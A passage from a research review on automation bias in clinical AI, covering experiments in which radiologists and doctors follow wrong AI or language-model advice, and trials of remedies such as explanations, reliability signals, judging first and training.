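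For the 44 less discriminating readers, CAD was associated with a gain of 0.016 in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the six most discriminating readers, it was associated with a loss of 0.145 on the 15 difficult ones (0.034 to 0.257). The gain amounts to about 32 extra correct recalls in nearly 2,000 readings, and the loss amounts to about 13 extra missed cancers in 90 readings. CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, which helps to explain the pattern. The best readers did worse mainly on cancers that CAD had not correctly marked. Without CAD, they had found 40% of the difficult cancers, while the other readers had found 29%.

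Povyakalo and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after looking at a plot of where the effects were largest, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The loss was also measured in only six readers.

Luck may also explain part of the loss among the best readers. Readers who rank highest in one round have usually been somewhat lucky, and they will tend to do less well in another round whatever help they receive. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because discriminating ability had no statistically significant correlation with sensitivity in the unaided round. With 50 readers and a p-value of 0.08, that result is weak evidence against a role for luck. The loss is therefore a hypothesis for a new trial to test. Even so, the reanalysis makes it unsafe to infer from an average effect of zero that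 a system has no influence.

### Suggestions that were wrong

A system can also propose a specific wrong answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez describes, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had supplied the ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the product credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

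| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column gives radiologists' scores when they had just seen the right answer, which may well have raised those scores above what they would have achieved unaided. The figures therefore do not measure the damage that AI does to radiologists, although people often quote them that way. If inexperienced readers would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 45 points rather than 60, and correct suggestions raised it by 15. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level often follow wrong suggestions, but not how much worse they do than with no suggestions at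 all.

### Wrong advice on written cases

Language models present their advice in fluent prose, with reasons. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All 44 participants were doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside their usual sources. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant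 was in, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors who received the altered recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. The preprint gives average scores of 73.3% for them and 84.9% for the others. If the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the altered ones by about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of new research for doctors. The loss was presumably larger among those who looked than the average for the whole group.

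Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors would also reason worse after reading a misprinted textbook or listening to a mistaken specialist, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is strong because the trial, like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, compared wrong advice only with right advice.

A third group of doctors would settle the dispute. They would receive the same altered recommendations, word for word, but attributed to a human consultant. If they also lost 14 points, the source would make no difference and the objection would stand. If they lost only 5, the other 9 points would measure the extra deference that doctors give to a machine. A fourth group with no recommendations would show whether doctors do worse with partly wrong advice than with none, which matters more to a hospital.

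An experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) comes close to the first of these comparisons. They gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that the doctors' diagnostic accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. This favours the explanation given by Zwaan and her co-authors. Doctors seem to be susceptible to wrong advice in general when they are uncertain, and labelling the advice as AI-generated may make little difference.

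Wrong advice does the same harm to a patient whatever the doctor's reason for following it, but a hospital's response should depend on that reason. Telling doctors to be suspicious of machines will help little if they cannot tell good advice from bad. An error by a language model can also put more patients at risk than the same error by a specialist. A specialist who is mistaken about a drug misleads the colleagues who ask her, whereas the model may mislead every doctor who asks.

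The trial also does not show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it. The loss of 14 points shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but untrained doctors might have lost the same amount or more.

### When users can see the outcomes

Participants in reading experiments do not usually learn whether each answer was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would abandon a faulty system once they could see what happened to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 doctors in total.

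Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and could give each one a new drug whose effectiveness was unproven. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the classification was meaningless. After deciding whether to treat a patient, the doctor immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness in each class from 0 to 100.

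In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their class. The correct rating was therefore 50 for both classes. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| Experiment | AI classification | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
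|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors treated "highly sensitive" patients far more often and came to believe that the drug worked better in them, rating it roughly 20 points higher. The classification does not account for all of the error in the table, because people readily come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate for that reason. A rating of 47 for a worthless drug in supposedly insensitive patients mostly reflects this illusion. The difference between the two classes measures reliance on the AI.

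Following the classification also made it harder for the doctors to discover that it was wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and the three she left untreated were too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. In the second, she treated about 23 patients in the high class, of whom about 16 recovered, but only 11 in the low class, of whom about 8 recovered. If she counted successes, the drug looked twice as good in the high class, and she would have had to compare recovery rates to see that they were the same. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective in them. That is only a correlation, however, and doctors who already believed in the drug would also have given more of it.

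In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the doctors about their attitude to AI and how reliable they thought the classification was. Neither answer predicted how closely the doctors followed the classification, which is further reason not to infer reliance from questionnaires about trust.

The doctors may have acted sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Medical training also encourages doctors to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate a bias from reasonable deference. They argue that deference might justify the treatment decisions but not the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Their argument is stronger for the second experiment, in which the doctors had left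 about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and could have noticed that most of them recovered.

The experiments have two limitations. The researchers recruited participants through an online survey platform and relied on their own statements that they were doctors. Also, no group received the same classification from a human source. However, the researchers had earlier given the task to anonymous internet users without explicitly attributing the classification to AI, and those users behaved the same way. As in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people seem to follow a wrong classification whether or not they believe a machine made it.

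### Does experience protect?

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues offers the best evidence that experience helps users resist wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Moderately experienced radiologists did hardly better than the inexperienced ones.

Other results are less encouraging. The readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience and still lost 32 points on the cancers that the system missed. In the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the doctors had practised for an average of 13 and 11 years respectively, and their results resembled those of the general public. In the reanalysis of the British trial, the readers who performed best unaided appeared to lose the most.

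The findings probably disagree partly because the systems made different kinds of error. A radiologist who sees "highly suspicious" beside a mammogram can look for the features that would justify the rating, and her experience helps her notice if they are absent. When the system fails to mark a cancer, she has to find it herself, and she may already have taken the absence of a mark as a reason to stop looking or to dismiss what she found. This would explain why experience helped against wrong suggestions but gave little visible protection against misses.

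Experience also has to be relevant to the case. The online experiments used an invented disease, so the doctors could not use their experience to check the classification. They had only general skill in weighing evidence, which a career in general practice may do little to develop. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might have done better.

Skilled readers can also lose more sensitivity simply because they find more cancers unaided. Suppose that a missing mark leads every reader to dismiss half of the difficult cancers she would otherwise have recalled. A reader who finds 40% of them unaided drops to 20%, while one who finds 20% drops to 10%, so the better reader loses twice as many percentage points. If the greater loss among the best six readers in the British trial is real, it might therefore reflect only the larger number of cancers they would have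 recalled without CAD, rather than greater trust in it.

This evidence suggests that a hospital should not rely on senior staff to catch what a system misses. The evidence that they will catch wrong suggestions within their own specialty is somewhat stronger. An experiment could test the explanation directly by exposing junior and senior readers to both kinds of error on the same films.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

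These experiments concentrate on cases where the system fails, so they provide little evidence about whether users are better off with it overall. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which people and AI together did better than either alone, but add that those studies usually involved systems with low error rates. According to *Medical Economics*, however, an essay in the American Medical Association's journal, *JAMA*, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

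Even if the essay is right, a clinician may gain from a system's help. A doctor who is right on 75% of cases alone might reach 82% by accepting some of the advice from a system that is right on 90%. The 82% already includes her losses on cases where the advice is wrong, and experiments with planted errors measure only those losses.

How much such losses matter depends on how often the system is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly. If 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded the same way, they would rate about 77% correctly. Without an unaided score on the same films, it is unclear whether 77% would be an improvement.

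Users might also respond differently in experiments than in practice. Frequent errors give them more chances to become suspicious, so experiments with many errors could underestimate how readily people follow a system that seldom fails. Experiments could also overestimate this if participants arrive with trust formed while using a better system, as they did in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. Those researchers found some indications that readers adjust to the proportion of cancers they expect and the proportion they expect CAD to miss. Because the bias could go in either direction, no single correction will turn a laboratory result into a clinical one.

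The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Real systems often fail on cases that are also hard for people, whereas researchers can plant errors in any case. If wrong advice leads doctors to abandon half of their correct answers, their accuracy falls by 45 percentage points on cases they would have got right 90% of the time, but by only 20 points on cases they would have got right 40% of the time. Errors planted on easy cases can therefore exaggerate the harm from each system failure. Alberdi and colleagues and Taib and colleagues used genuine misses by real programs, so their results are a better guide to the effects of such misses, although both sets of cases contained far too many of them.

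Planted errors may also lack the pattern of real ones. A real system may fail repeatedly on one kind of patient, which users could learn to recognise. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reproduced such a pattern. Participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples by the proportion of dark and light cells. One group saw recommendations from a fictitious AI that was right on 50 samples and wrong on all 10 that had one particular proportion. Vinas and colleagues cite the study among those in which people did not sufficiently correct an AI's mistakes.

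These test sets are also enriched, with far more cancer than a clinic sees. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which mammographers' accuracy on a test set correlated only weakly with their accuracy in practice. The extra cancer cannot explain why readers with CAD did worse than readers without it, because both groups read the same women's mammograms. But it could have made the difference larger or smaller than it would be in a clinic, as could the fact that no participant's mistake left a real patient untreated.

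Long-term use is the hardest condition for these experiments to reproduce. Most observed people during one or two sessions, and months of use could change their behaviour in either direction. Vinas and colleagues showed each doctor 60 immediate outcomes, which is more feedback than a screening reader gets on most of her decisions, but this did not correct the doctors' beliefs. The result is evidence against the hope that users will correct themselves just by seeing outcomes. However, doctors who worked with one drug and one system for a year, and discussed failures with colleagues, might learn things they could not learn in a single session.

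Planted errors establish cause well when researchers assign them at random, as Qazi and colleagues did. The two groups of doctors differed only by chance before they saw the recommendations, so the errors probably explain the lower scores of the group that received them. Such an experiment measures what happens once the system has failed, so it can supply the conditional miss rate in the formula for combined errors. The formula also requires the system's own miss rate, which has to be measured in the patients who will be exposed to the system. A hospital could collect the cases that its system got wrong during a trial period, mix them with ordinary ones, and have its own staff read them with and without the system in random order. This would test the hospital's own users on its own system's errors, although the users would still know they were being tested.

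## Experiments on explanations, warnings and other remedies

The trained doctors in the Pakistani trial scored 14 points lower when half of a language model's recommendations contained errors. Designers and hospitals have tried to reduce such losses by having the system explain its answer, telling users how reliable it is, withholding the answer until users have formed their own, and training users. A fair test of these remedies must include cases where the system is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because a remedy that reduces over-reliance can also reduce the system's benefits. For example, a notice telling doctors to ignore the system would eliminate both.

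### Heat maps

If a system shows the reasons for its answer, a user who knows the subject can check them and reject the answer if they are unsound. Regulatory guidance has called for explanations partly for this reason, as AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* notes. For systems that read images, the explanation is often a heat map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output.

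Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested image explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, with and without a model's predictions. Half of them also saw explanations. With a sound model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models made clinicians' diagnoses much worse. The explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians who saw these explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the biased predictions.

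A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how they influenced it. A doctor who sees colour over a patient's ribs has to work out that the ribs are irrelevant and that the diagnosis is therefore suspect. She may instead suppose that the model has detected something she can't see.

Heat maps may also add little when the system is working well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and because the neurosurgeons worked through the conditions in sequence, practice could account for some of the improvement.

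*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations in words and marked image regions. Whether the extra trust is an improvement depends on how often it is warranted.

### Explanations in prose

Language models can now explain a diagnosis in fluent prose. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared such explanations with other formats in two experiments. Their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats: the prediction with the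 model's confidence, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by a language model.

| What lay users saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
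| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI without making them better at judging it. The language model's explanations were best overall only because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to a system that was wrong on more than about 42% of images, they would do better with the prediction alone.

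Overall accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, but a missed melanoma can kill.

The wrong explanations were persuasive because they seldom contained made-up details. In one case, the AI mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular, but a lay reader could not have known that the irregularity was not enough to indicate melanoma.

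In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Unaided, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a language model's explanation, although the difference between formats could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points in any format. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against it, whereas lay people use the same reasons to form an opinion.

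That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. When physicians are right on only about one case in nine, bad advice can hardly lower their accuracy. To show that physicians resist bad advice, researchers would need cases that physicians usually get right alone.

Xu and colleagues tried to address the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, and found more such people among the students. However, the label also applies to anyone who would have got the other cases wrong without the AI. The same problem affects their finding that deferential users had lower accuracy to begin with (among lay people, 65.8% against 72.5%), because less able people are more likely to be classed as deferential even if they ignore the AI.

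The explanations did have one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence followed their accuracy more closely with a language model's explanation (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could matter in practice even if explanations don't improve a doctor's first answer, because a doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are less certain can order a test or ask a colleague.

### Reasoning steps and lists of alternatives

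*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group had no AI support. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

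| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning steps helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The last column does not support that conclusion very well, because radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses a little more often, and they received more of them because GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step.

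The researchers checked in two ways whether better advice explained the result, and got conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained. When they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage disappeared. The second check controls for correctness more cleanly but leaves out the cases where the formats could differ most. A better experiment would give every group the same diagnosis for each case and vary only the reasons.

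Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the other groups. This result is more striking because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list would seem to help them do that. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of anything missing from it. In one case, a woman had a mass in a blind eye and tumours elsewhere, and the diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's list of five did not include melanoma, although its step-by-step answer did reach it.

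Radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, although results differed between formats. A hospital would probably learn little about which format is safer by asking its staff which they prefer.

Another option is to show users the evidence rather than argue for a conclusion. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research, with the source documents one click away. Participants named these documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. In earlier research that the paper describes, answers with links to sources reduced over-reliance, but people opened a source only 22–28% of the time. For a doctor, the equivalent would be the relevant passage of a treatment guideline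 on the screen, without a written argument for the AI's recommendation.

### Telling users how reliable the system is

A user who overestimates a system might rely on it less if she knew its true accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested this with a lie-detection task based on transcripts from a game show. People who didn't know that their AI adviser was poor did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers disclosed the adviser's true accuracy. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew how good it was.

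Users also need to know their own accuracy. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants were told how accurate an algorithm was and given training and feedback that let them assess their own skill. Comparing the two encouraged them to rely on the algorithm selectively. Few doctors could make this comparison, because few know how often their own diagnoses are right.

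Knowing a system's overall accuracy can help a user decide whether to consult it at all, but not identify the cases on which it is wrong. If a doctor learns that a system is right 85% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, she has a reason to follow it on every case. In an experiment with 272 participants, showing people the system's overall accuracy did not help them use its advice well, but showing them its performance on similar past cases did. In Lee and See's terms, the record on similar cases gives trust more specificity. A mammography system could show, for example, that it had caught 95% of past cancers with calcium deposits and 55% of those in dense tissue.

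A signal can also be specific to a single case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the team that ran the Pakistani trial, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 doctors trained to use AI to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a score with a red, orange or green light.

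According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was based on three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). It was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. Even a green light came with a standard warning about AI errors.

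Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval runs from a gain too small to matter much to one as large as the loss in the earlier trial. If the signals affected only the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But they may have risen by more, and scores on the other cases fallen, if an orange or red light discouraged doctors from following correct advice. The same doctors saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

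### When the warning is wrong

If a light can be wrong, users must also decide how much to trust the light. Suppose a language model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a simpler, two-colour light turns red for 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Green | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

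The light has sorted the recommendations well, but more than half of the 170 marked red are right, and a doctor still has to decide which of them to reject. She also has less reason to check the ones marked green, 20 of which are wrong.

Suppose a user would follow 60 of 100 wrong recommendations without a warning light. With a light that marks 80 of them red and the other 20 green, she follows 30% of the red ones and 90% of the green ones, or 24 and 18, so her errors fall from 60 to 42. If the light marked only 40 of them red, she would follow 12 red ones and 54 green ones, for a total of 66 errors, more than with no light. With these habits, the light reduces her errors only if it catches more than half of the wrong recommendations.

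Whether it can do so depends on whether the models that rate the advice make the same mistakes as the model that gives it. The trial favoured the light, because the researchers had written the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations and there was no particular reason for the three models to share them. But if ChatGPT recommends an outdated treatment because most of its training material did, other models trained on similar material may well rate it favourably, and the light will turn green. This is the City group's problem of coincident errors, here between two machines instead of a machine and its reader. Clinics in Kenya have used coloured alerts with real patients, but a trial of this light would need cases that ChatGPT got wrong by itself.

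### Judging first

Users who record their own judgment before seeing the system's answer have to search the case themselves, and the answer cannot influence what they notice first. CAD's designers intended readers to work this way.

The skin experiments tested order as well as format. Some participants decided, saw the AI's output and decided again. Others saw the output from the start, decided, and then reconsidered with the output hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, among both lay people and physicians. Seeing the output first seemed to make more users deferential, by 8 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who saw language-model explanations. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for judging first. Because final accuracy barely differed, it is better evidence that order affects how people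 use advice than that it affects how many patients get the right diagnosis.

In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues (2025, *From Tool to Teammate*) compared using a language model for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion. Clinicians did better with the model than with conventional resources either way, and neither order was clearly better.

Advice may also be more useful when shown early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A doctor who has already diagnosed heartburn may dismiss a suggestion of heart disease that would have led her to ask different questions had she seen it at the start. Judging first therefore helps doctors keep a correct first impression despite bad advice, but it may also make them reject good advice that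 would correct a mistake. Which effect is larger depends on how often the doctor and the system are each right, so the best order may differ between weak and strong systems.

Software can also hide its marks until the reader asks about a particular spot. Hupse and colleagues (2013) tested this in mammography. Readers clicked on a suspicious region, and the program showed its assessment if it had marked that region. Readers detected malignant masses better this way than unaided, whereas ordinary CAD marks did not significantly improve detection.

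Hidden marks prevent one of the three errors of omission that Alberdi and colleagues describe. A reader cannot cut her search short because an image has no marks, since every image looks unmarked until she clicks. She can still click on a doubtful shadow, get no response and wrongly dismiss it. She also loses the program's help with cancers she has not noticed, which was the original purpose of CAD.

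### Forcing users to think

Requiring a first judgment is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing an interface to make users think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an online experiment with 199 people. One design required participants to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy effortful thinking.

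Low ratings matter because clinicians can often work around software they dislike. If a hospital requires doctors to enter a first diagnosis, a hurried doctor can type "unclear" and move on. Such measures also take time. A 30-second delay on each of 100 images would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's session, and she might prevent more errors by spending that time on the ten hardest images.

Forcing can also increase under-reliance. In a face-matching task, delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but users also disregarded correct advice more often. This trade-off seems worthwhile where wrong advice does serious harm and users are fairly accurate without help, but it would have been a bad one for the physicians who could name only one skin disease in nine.

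### Training

Training could help users by correcting false beliefs about how AI works or by giving them practice in telling good advice from bad. AI literacy courses mostly seem to start with the first. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined both, with a lecture on what AI can and cannot do followed by a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot.

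There is little evidence that such courses protect doctors from wrong advice. Neither *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* nor the later trial, which required at least 10 hours of training, had an untrained group for comparison. Doctors in the later trial still benefited from the reliability signals, so their training had left room for improvement.

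Training may do more to help doctors benefit from a system when it is right than to protect them when it is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models improve doctors' performance more when the doctors also receive training. Part of the benefit may come from learning to ask better questions, which would not necessarily make doctors better at rejecting wrong answers.

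Researchers could test a training course by randomly assigning doctors to the course or a waiting list, then giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. If the course works as intended, doctors who take it will reject more of the wrong recommendations than those on the waiting list and accept as many of the right ones. If they reject more of both, the course has only made them suspicious. The experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that the course should include feedback on the doctors' own accuracy, which a lecture on the weaknesses of AI cannot provide.

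The table sets out the results for each remedy.

| Remedy | Effect when the system is wrong | Effect when the system is right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | No significant protection from a biased model | Little gain beyond the prediction itself | Can raise trust without raising accuracy |
| Prose explanations for lay people | Larger loss: 21 points, against 15 with the prediction alone | Larger gain: 13 points, against 9 | More confidence in wrong answers |
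| Prose explanations for physicians | Almost no change, but on a task where they had little to lose | No significant advantage over the prediction alone in overall accuracy | Time to read them |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as with a bare diagnosis | They followed right diagnoses slightly more often | About 190 words per case instead of 60 |
| List of five diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often | No increase in following right diagnoses | About 210 words per case |
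| Overall accuracy figure | Restored users' own performance when the adviser was poor | No difference when the adviser was good | Cannot identify the wrong answers |
| Case-by-case light, with accuracy figure | Probably helps; the 7.6-point gain covers right and wrong advice together | Unclear; may put users off correct advice | Extra models to run; false reassurance from a wrong green light |
| Judging first | Fewer deferential users, but no difference in final accuracy | May waste suggestions that would have helped early on | Two decisions on every case |
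| Hidden CAD marks | Keeps readers searching, but they can still dismiss a spot that gets no response | Better detection of masses than unaided | No help with cancers the reader never notices |
| Cognitive forcing | Less over-reliance | Can lead users to disregard correct advice | Time, and users dislike it |
| Training | Trained doctors still lost 14 points; no untrained group for comparison | May increase the benefit | 10 to 20 hours per doctor in the two trials |

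## Surveys and interviews: what users say about trust and what they do

Asking staff whether they trust a system costs much less than testing how they use it, but it can miss real differences, as it did with the radiologists who found GPT-4's formats about equally helpful.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

In the best-known questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, users rate their agreement with 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", on a scale from one to seven. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire divides trust into what users think of the system, including whether they find it understandable and competent, and how they feel about it, including their faith in it and attachment to it.

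A trust questionnaire measures a user's attitude to the system as a whole, but users decide whether to rely on it case by case. If a doctor and a system agree about 90 of 100 patients, her trust can change her decision only for the other 10. For those patients, her confidence in her own diagnosis also matters, as Lee found with plant operators. She may also have made up her mind before seeing the system's advice. If users fill in the questionnaire after the task, a high score may be a result of agreeing with the system rather than a cause of it.

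Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, measured trust and agreement among 47 intensive-care doctors in Israel. The doctors reviewed three cases with a simulated system that predicted bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). One group saw the ten measurements that had most influenced the algorithm. The other two groups saw the measurements that doctors normally use, and one of them also had to type the values in. The doctors said whether they agreed with each prediction, then answered 14 items from Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire. Seeing the familiar measurements raised trust scores (P = .05), but the groups did not differ in how often they agreed with the system.

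This is weak evidence of a gap between trust and reliance. Each group had 15 or 16 doctors and made fewer than 50 decisions. If doctors accepted about three-quarters of the predictions, the experiment could easily have missed a 15-point difference in acceptance rates between two groups. The predictions were also all correct, so the experiment could not show whether more trusting doctors would have followed wrong ones.

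Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a design by its trust scores. The doctors who reported the least trust were the only ones who saw what had driven the prediction. That information might or might not have helped them catch an error, but a designer who wanted high trust scores would remove it either way.

### What trauma teams said and did

Interviews can reveal reasons that ratings don't. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display for teams that treat severely injured children. They first surveyed 19 doctors about what it should contain. Seventeen wanted it to recommend treatments, while only three wanted details of how well the model performed. The nine emergency doctors they interviewed wanted clear advice but also the freedom to ignore it. One said that a "medium risk" label would raise the question, "is it recommended, or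 is it not?"

The researchers then gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases with a time limit. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. For some cases they had no help, for some a running summary of the findings, and for the rest the summary followed by recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. In written answers afterwards, 18 clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Several who ignored them thought the recommendations lacked nuance. Others did not trust a system that could be wrong and whose training nobody had explained to them.

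The software recorded what the clinicians did. In 97 decisions, a clinician had already given an answer when a conflicting recommendation appeared.

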